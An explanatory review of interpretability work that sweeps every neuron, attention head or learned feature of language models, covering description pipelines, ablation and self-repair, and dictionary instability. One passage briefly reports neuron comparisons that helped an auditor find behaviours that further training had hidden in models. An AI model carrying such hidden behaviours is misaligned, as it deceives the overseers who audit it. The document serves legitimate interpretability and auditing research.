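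The next test compared ROTATE's descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues for 150 random Llama neurons. A judging model read an activating excerpt and picked the description that explained it better. ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons on excerpts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. Their lead was largest in this range, where the older descriptions were based on the fewest examples. ROTATE had a small advantage because its descriptions used text from the same collection as those excerpts, though not the same passages.

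ROTATE could in principle run on every neuron of a model, but so far the published evidence that its channels match what neurons do comes from these samples. The simpler product vU has been applied to a whole model, but without a comparable test of what the neurons do on real text.

### Pushing every neuron

Researchers can also learn what a neuron contributes by forcing it on and reading what the model writes. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) does this for all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B. It adds each neuron's output vector to the model's running total, once in the positive direction and once in the negative, and prompts the model with "Who are you?" each time. Qwen normally replies that it is a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. One example, "I am a smallpox virus," came from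 pushing neuron 271 of layer 7 in the positive direction.

The pushes are very large. If r is the typical length of the model's vector at that layer, the program changes the vector h to

h ± α · r · v/‖v‖

and starts with α = 1.25, so what it adds is longer than what was there before. If the reply is incoherent, the program tries again with a weaker push, down to α = 0.5. A neuron in ordinary use will rarely contribute anything close to that. The smallpox reply shows that the direction can derail the model's account of itself, but it doesn't show that neuron 271 has anything to do with viruses in normal text. Pushing the same distance in random directions would help to separate the two, because some random pushes might produce strange personas as well.

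The sweep covers every neuron and sign, but uses only one prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and no person has checked its labels. When the push is strong, about a third of replies change if only the batch changes, a problem Thinking Machines also found in ordinary servers. The clear personas are more stable, and 536 of the 580 that the project reran in three batch layouts reappeared.

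### Are neurons the right thing to list?

Describing every neuron is much less useful if neurons aren't the units a model works in. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons aren't natural units for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The low scores for GPT-2 XL were consistent with this view, and many researchers turned to learned features instead.

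Superposition is the usual explanation for why a neuron responds to several concepts. A model that needs more concepts than it has neurons can store them as overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent several. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. For example, a model could use two neurons to store one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the concepts don't outnumber the neurons and their directions don't overlap.

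Three lines of work in 2026 have reopened the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, can be as small when made of neurons as when made of sparse autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer. This is good evidence that neurons are a workable basis for those tasks, but the circuits come from particular sets of prompts, so they don't show what the same neurons do elsewhere.

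Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata started the OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. The paper divides each neuron into two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

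According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to respond to a random mixture of things usually started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the image model behind the cat-and-car example with newer design features but the same size and data. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer.

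The 90% comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and the closer checks used small samples. Deciding what counts as one job is a bigger problem than sample size, since even 1,000 random poles would give a good estimate of the share. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. A strict reader could call that three jobs, and Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices. A sample also can't show which neurons are the exceptions. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so an exception rate of 2% to 4% would mean between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, and someone looking for hidden behaviour might care most about those.

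The companion study by Tigges and colleagues has firmer numbers, all from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. That supports describing neurons by their strong activations, since the weak ones matter little in total. Given a neuron's description, a judging model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the test compared passages with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random one than from a passage about Utah. The study also found some neurons that each have truly unrelated roles.

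inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Gemma 3's share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The 92.2% figure also leaves out a block that processes every token. With that block included, the model in Goodfire's study keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule instead of 7.8%. None of this shows that individual neurons are hard to describe, and a test of the 90% claim is still to come. It does mean that an explanation of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of well-described neurons.

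Another reply is that a neuron's description depends on the text used to produce it. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted to look inside models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may not fit it in those situations, and describing more neurons won't help with that.

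Part of the disagreement goes away once we separate what triggers a neuron from what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the Llama chat model that promotes the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple. The description from Choi and colleagues' sweep doesn't mention "John".

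In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the two are different measurements. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

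The pessimistic view drew on descriptions of every neuron written by a weak describer, while the optimistic view rests on better tools but only samples of neurons, prompts or both. Choi and colleagues' complete set of descriptions supports a position between the two. Many of them describe strong activations well, but the "John" neuron is a reason for caution about the rest.

Neurons have one practical advantage over learned features, because the model itself fixes the list. Neuron 2,760 of layer 28 is still there after developers train the model further, so they can compare it before and after. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of several further-trained models with the same neuron in the original, without needing a dictionary of learned features. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training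 had hidden in the models. The neurons they picked generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

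## What has been learned by examining every attention head?

A model also has a fixed number of attention heads, sometimes few enough for one person to inspect them all. GPT-2 Small has 144. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) described what each of these heads seems to do. Krzyzanowski inspected them by hand.

A head is harder to describe than a neuron, because it has a weight for every pair of positions instead of one activation per token, and its output can point in many directions. Kissane and colleagues therefore went by way of learned features. For each layer, they laid the outputs of the 12 heads end to end and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. The direction d of each feature then has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice roughly indicates how much that head contributes:

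share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

If one head's slice is as long as the other eleven put together, its share is one half. For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest shares, read text that activated them, and looked for a common theme.

In the first four layers, the themes were mostly single words and common word pairs. Themes in the middle layers were more abstract, such as phrases that give reasons or describe time and distance. The last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments. Some heads had roles that other researchers had already described, like attending to the previous token or continuing a sequence from 16 to 17. Other heads had roles that had not been described before, such as copying prepositions from earlier in the text.

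All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, hence the estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The 90% includes eight heads with just one or two odd features and four with two clear roles. The remaining 118, or 82% of all heads, are the stronger cases.

Kissane and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features agree may have other roles further down the list. But some heads labelled polysemantic may have only one role. All ten features of L5H10 (layer 5, head 10, counting from zero) track the topic of a text, and Krzyzanowski counted it as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. A more lenient reader could count tracking topics as one role, as with the Titanic neuron.

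Kissane and colleagues call the method a rough heuristic. It uses only ten features, the share is an imperfect measure, and the method misses work that several heads do together. They confirmed one case without using features. L10H2 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web addresses, and removing it did more damage on each task than removing any of the other 11 heads in its layer. Most of the other labels rest on one person's reading.

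### One number for every head

A quicker kind of sweep is to compute one number for each head and examine the heads with extreme values. The best-known of these numbers is the induction score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random sequences of tokens. At each token, the head attends to the token that came next last time and makes the model more likely to produce it again. After "cup river seven cup", it would make "river" more likely.

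The score covers only the attention part. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and average the weight that a head puts on the right earlier position. Here is an invented example with three tokens, "cup river seven cup river seven":

| Token in the second half | Where an induction head should attend | Weight there |
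| --- | --- | --- |
| cup | first "river" | 0.9 |
| river | first "seven" | 0.8 |
| seven | second "cup" | 0.7 |

This head scores 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over every position so far would score 0.21 here and about 0.014 on the full-length test.

A single run gives the attention weights of every head, so this sweep takes little compute even for large models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. About 3% scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports the same kind of scores for the heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters. Heads can also be scored on relations chosen beforehand, such as country to capital, as *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes.

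But the ranking depends on the test text. Kissane and colleagues found that L5H1 in GPT-2 Small scores below 0.3 when only one preceding token matches and above 0.7 when the match is longer. L5H5, in the same layer, scores 0.7 with a single match. A sweep that used only short matches would miss most of what L5H1 does.

A high score also doesn't show that the model relies on the head for a broader ability. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested this on 12 models with 48 to 1,200 heads each. They gave every head a second score for how well it carries a summary of the task. They took the head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability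 of the right answer.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by task score hardly overlapped, but heads near the top of one list usually ranked high on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top task heads, models with over a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads. Removing task heads lowered accuracy far more. Earlier researchers probably credited induction heads with effects that came from heads scoring high on both measures.

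Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten worked examples, while Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads did matter more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

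### HeadVis

Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for finding and studying unusual heads. The public version has metrics for every head of Gemma 3 1B and some heads of Claude Haiku 3.5. It plots each head as a point, and the user chooses the axes from the head's layer, its number and several metrics. One metric is the induction score, computed on ordinary text instead of random tokens. The user can then open a head and see where its attention goes in many documents. The published case studies cover only four heads, all from Haiku 3.5.

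One induction head matches sounds. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", as if the earlier line had also ended in "gleam". The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it can miss heads like this.

Another head was already known for computing the length of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Its activations for these three jobs formed separate clusters, which makes it a convincing example of a polysemantic head. But the description "years from 1000 to 1999" was slightly wrong. When they tested every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit they hadn't noticed in the sample texts.

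The third head was known for picking out answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of its top excerpts contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to find whatever the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single role, but they examined only a handful of examples and couldn't state the role precisely enough to test it.

The fourth head attends to places that don't belong. The test used 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. On ordinary text the pattern was much messier, and Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does. They spent far more effort on each of these heads than anyone could spend by hand on every head in a model, so one-line labels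 for all 144 heads are best treated as first guesses.

### Removing one head at a time

Ablation measures how much a head matters without requiring anyone to say what it does. For each head h, a program computes

Δₕ = average loss without head h − average loss with every head

A positive Δₕ means that the head helps the model predict the text. The program can replace the head's output with zeros, an average, or the head's output on unrelated text. It can use a score for a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, instead of the loss.

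In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ran an early test of a translation model's attention heads, removing them one at a time. Only eight of the 96 heads that process the source sentence made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved. At the 1% significance level they used, about one such result would be expected by chance.

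They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply after that. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used a method that learns which heads to switch off. It removed 38 of 48 heads from one part of another translation model, which lowered the model's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. The method removed the heads with specialised roles last.

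Almost any single head can be removed, but not all of them together. Δₕ measures what a head adds while the others are still present, so two heads that do the same job can both score close to zero. Michel and colleagues got a better order for removing heads from a gradient-based estimate than from the measured effects of removing each head alone. The estimate is the average size of ∂L/∂ξₕ, where L is the loss and ξₕ is a number that multiplies the head's output. One forward and one backward pass gives the estimate for every head.

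*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a similarly diffuse result from removing each of a model's 448 heads to see which ones made it take a shortcut based on names. The largest effect of any single head was 8.8 percentage points, or seven of the 80 test items. Even removing all 16 heads in a layer lowered the shortcut rate by at most 12 points, from 66.9% to 54.7%.

A small effect can also come from a mistake in the test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a coding error that is easy to make: zeroing part of the attention block's final output. The heads have already been mixed together by then, so this removes a bit of every head instead of one whole head. With the error fixed, the ranking of all 144 heads in the test model was nearly the same on two separate sets of data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The top five heads from one set also had much larger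 effects on the other than matched groups of control heads did, so the winner's curse alone doesn't explain their high ranking.

### Self-repair

Even a correct ablation can understate a head's importance, because later parts of the model may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another partly made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

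Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect head by head. A head's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing later reacted, removing the head would lower the score by exactly that amount, so

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the ablation measures less than half of the head's direct contribution.

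Rushing and Nanda removed every head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of ordinary text, and tested other models too. Removing heads in later layers often triggered some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head. So no single correction factor would fix a sweep's results, although a head with a large effect will usually still stand out.

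Some of the repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing its final scores, a model divides its vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to S′ and everything left gets scaled up:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling hides more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this mechanism accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average. They recommend holding S fixed during ablation, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros, because zeros tend to change the vector's length the most.

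Other repair comes from components that normally cancel part of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

The standard example is a task for GPT-2 Small in which "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name. The model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 above "John", which makes it about 13 times as probable. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by measuring each remaining head twice:

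backup score of head u = effect of removing u after the main heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

This takes about twice as many runs as an ordinary sweep. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for guessing. When Gong and colleagues started by removing a different trio of heads, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on removing the right ones. Someone has to identify the main heads beforehand, and GPT-2 Small alone has 487,344 possible trios.

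Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to switch on were pushing against the main signal all along. Instead of just deleting the signal, they turned it down in steps. If λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 with the signal gone and −1 with it reversed, a later component's contribution is close to a straight line:

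E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ makes the component a counterweight. For example, with own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the normal model and 2 once the signal is gone. An ordinary sweep would show no effect, so a counterweight is easy to mistake for a dormant backup.

In the name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in those heads, but the other three remain unexplained. The team's other experiments all used one kind of true-or-false question. In those experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, so the mix of causes probably differs between tasks.

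### One head in depth

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is an unusually well-understood attention head that counteracts some predictions from earlier layers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain what it does on all kinds of text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers the score for repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war".

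They checked both halves of this mechanism in the weights, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. Both checks used a simplified setting in which each position holds information about only one token.

To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains in real text, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version that could only suppress copies. They replaced the rest of its output with an average and compared the result with replacing the output entirely:

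effect explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(no head)

D measures how far the model's predictions move from normal, and is 0 if they don't move. Over a large sample of web text, the explanation accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, and for 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. The explanation doesn't cover exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and the remaining 23% could include other roles the head plays.

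Krzyzanowski's inspection of all 144 heads also linked copy suppression to L10H7, but it couldn't have produced a figure like 76.9%. The detailed study also helps explain self-repair. When the three main heads are removed in the name task, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, account for 39% of the compensation, because they no longer have a confident prediction to suppress.

Studying one head closely can also produce a new metric for testing every head. McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out most were among the three that most strongly push the model away from the correct name.

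## What have sweeps of every learned feature found?

Unlike a model's neurons or heads, the features in a learned dictionary don't have a set number, because whoever trains the dictionary chooses its size. Some features may never fire during a sweep. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and its dictionaries of about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features didn't fire. Most of these weren't useless, since only 5% didn't fire when the pieces were 1,024 tokens long, as in training. On text more like the dictionaries' training data, only 1% didn't fire, even with 256-token pieces.

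One concept can also take up many entries, which researchers call feature splitting. In Mistral-7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies 12 features that contribute most to the representation of months and plots 77 that respond to the names of months. A general feature can also have gaps. A feature for words that start with L may stay off for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature responds to it instead, so someone who relied on the first feature's description to find every L word would miss "lion".

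### Another training run, another list

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible.

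Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and only 30% of the 131,000 features in a dictionary from Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

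A feature can be interpretable even if it has no match in another run. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted well where it fired. The most similar feature in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. A sweep of every feature in the second run's dictionary would therefore have missed the first feature.

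If each new run independently has a 30% chance of containing a given feature, five runs will all miss it 17% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will all miss it 77% of the time, and a researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So even a study that goes through a whole dictionary covers only a sample of the features that different runs would produce.

In a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of those dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8%. The results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because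 this test compared only decoder directions and the dictionaries were smaller.

The unstable features also matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Many unstable features track spellings, such as words that start with "Tor". As a group, they cover much the same region of the model's activations in every run, even though the individual features differ. This overlap is reassuring for someone who wants to reconstruct a layer, but less so for someone looking for a rare concept, because unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones.

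The usual check on a dictionary, how well it reconstructs the layer, doesn't reveal the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. One trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the layer almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The match also depends a lot on the type of autoencoder, since a different type reached 47% with the same amount of text.

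*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that good design choices can raise consistency between runs to about 0.80. This number is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that recur. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that this share is often below 50%, and recommends reporting it alongside reconstruction quality.

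### Describing millions of features

Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI built a pipeline that describes features much as the neuron projects described neurons. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. The team drew the excerpts from the feature's whole range of activation strengths, which sometimes made the descriptions too vague. When they used only the strongest activations, the descriptions were more specific but often failed to cover weaker ones. Because the excerpts are so short, a feature that depends on something 100 tokens back will probably get a poor description with either method.

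A good score for a feature's description has to penalise both matching text where the feature doesn't fire and missing text where it does. EleutherAI illustrates these mistakes with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In 20 excerpts that contain "stop", the feature might fire in ten, six times after "don't" and four times after "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" would match all 20 excerpts, including the ten where the feature doesn't fire. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" would match only the six excerpts with "don't" and miss the four with "won't".

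OpenAI's older method, which simulates a feature's activation on each token, takes a lot of compute and often leaves out text on which the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues introduced five alternative scores. They also had people rate 81 descriptions and measured how well four of the new scores agreed with those ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

| Score | What it tests | Agreement with people |
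| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Can a language model use the description to pick the excerpts in which the feature fires? | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Can it tell whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature? | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Does the description make activating excerpts easier to predict than a placeholder description does? | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Does a small model rate the description as more similar to activating excerpts than to others? | 0.32 |
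| Intervention | Does changing the feature make the model write text that fits the description? | not compared |

Fuzzing agreed with people slightly better than simulation, which scored 0.60, and needed much less computation. Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. For example, a description that names the right token but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

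The intervention score works differently from the other four because it changes the model. If z is the description, the score is

S = average log P(z | text written with the feature changed) − average log P(z | text written normally)

where P is the probability that a second language model gives to the description after reading the text. If the changed text makes the description ten times as probable, S is ln 10, or about 2.3. Strong changes can make almost any feature look easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only changes of equal strength.

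Paulo and Belrose used the pipeline to describe and score every feature in two of their Pythia dictionaries. The average detection score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62, and a quarter scored above 0.8. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored clearly higher than neurons. They compared the design choices on only about 500 features, and much of the evidence on how to describe features well comes from samples rather than full sweeps.

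High scores are also fairly easy to get. The excerpts in which a feature doesn't fire are usually random, and few random excerpts contain "stop", so the description "the word 'stop'" would score almost perfectly even if the feature fired on only some uses of the word. EleutherAI ran a harder test on 300 descriptions by asking a language model to use each one to write ten texts that should activate the feature. Many of the descriptions didn't produce texts that activated it. Gerasimov and colleagues even got high detection scores for features of a GPT-2 with random weights, another case of the dead-salmon problem. Those features rarely recurred between runs, so checking for recurrence would have caught the mistake.

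### Why good features get bad descriptions

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) splits the quality of a feature's description into four parts. *Clarity* measures whether text written to fit the description activates the feature more than random text does. *Responsiveness* measures whether existing text that fits the description activates the feature more than existing text that doesn't. *Purity* measures whether the feature activates strongly only on text that fits. *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the described concept.

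One feature responds to the idiom of having something "under your belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored well on responsiveness and purity because the excerpts that activated the feature did mention belts. It scored badly on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly produce text about clothing. A better description could fix this. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so the description "each" had low purity, and no short description would fix that.

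Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random neurons or features at a time from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows average scores for descriptions they wrote with the same method.

| What they described | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features, dictionary of about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features, dictionary of about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

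A clarity of 0.57 means that text written to fit the description produces a higher activation than random text about 79% of the time. Features from the smaller dictionary had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity, so they seem to be cleaner units that are harder to describe precisely. The larger dictionary scored lower on all four measures, whereas Paulo and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries scored higher. The two teams used different tests and models, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

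Puri and colleagues also rechecked the Llama neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues. The 10% of sampled descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest of the sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A description chosen by one score can therefore leave out other things the neuron responds to.

A low score doesn't show whether the feature or its description is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for separating the two and applies it to all 16,384 features of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Three language models describe each feature, and each description gets three scores. The tool then helps a person decide whether the feature is well explained, fires on text with no clear pattern, splits a concept arbitrarily with another feature, or has a description that missed a spelling pattern or a context. There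 are too many features to judge by hand, so people label a small set and a classifier trained on their labels sorts most of the others. Every feature ends up with a label, but most labels are predictions of what a person would have decided.

Some features are hard to describe from the text that activates them because their main role is to change what the model writes next. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature in a Pythia model that fires on punctuation and function words with no obvious pattern, so a description of that text would be nearly useless. But the feature promotes the tokens "her", "she" and "herself", so "promotes female pronouns" is a short and probably correct description.

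Two features can look almost identical but do different things. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that respond to "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed a model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other had no effect on that answer, but changed the model's answer when they asked for green's numerical colour code.

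Goel, Kauvar and Turner then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the excerpts that activated each feature most. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and they were deliberately difficult. Still, a full set of descriptions based on activating text may be a poor guide to which features cause a behaviour.

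### Switching off every feature in a cell model

The clearest comparison between a full sweep of a dictionary and a hand-picked selection comes from Geneformer, a biology model trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. It reads a cell as a list of genes in order of activity, with one token per gene. Kendiukhov trained a dictionary of 4,608 features for each of the model's 18 layers and first tested 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the clearest links to known biology. Kendiukhov then tested 4,065 features of layer 5 in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026).

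For each of them, the program set the feature's activation to zero, ran the rest of the model and recorded the features in layers 6, 11 and 17. It did this for 20 cells from a line of human leukaemia cells. For every later feature, it computed

d = (average activation after the removal − average activation in the normal run) / standard deviation

An effect counted if the absolute value of d was above 0.5 and its consistency was above 0.7. Consistency is presumably the share of cases in which the change went in the same direction. If a later feature normally averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and its average falls to 1.4 after the removal, d is −0.6, which passes the first threshold.

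The sweep found 1,393,850 effects among about 56 million possible pairs of an earlier and a later feature. The average feature had 343 effects, but 72 features had more than 1,000 each. Kendiukhov calls the features with the most effects "hubs". The top hub had 2,138 effects and was labeled as related to reducing gene expression. Kendiukhov describes the total as a 27-fold expansion over the earlier selection, but the two runs differed in more than the number of features.

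| | Selected features | Full sweep of layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features removed | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Effects found | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Average effects per feature | 1,737 | 343 |

The sweep removed about 136 times as many features but found only 27 times as many effects, or about a fifth as many per feature. Most of that drop probably comes from measuring fewer layers, since the averages per later layer are much closer, at about 145 effects for the selected features and 114 for the sweep. The remaining difference could come from the smaller number of cells, the choice of layers, or the selected features being more influential than average.

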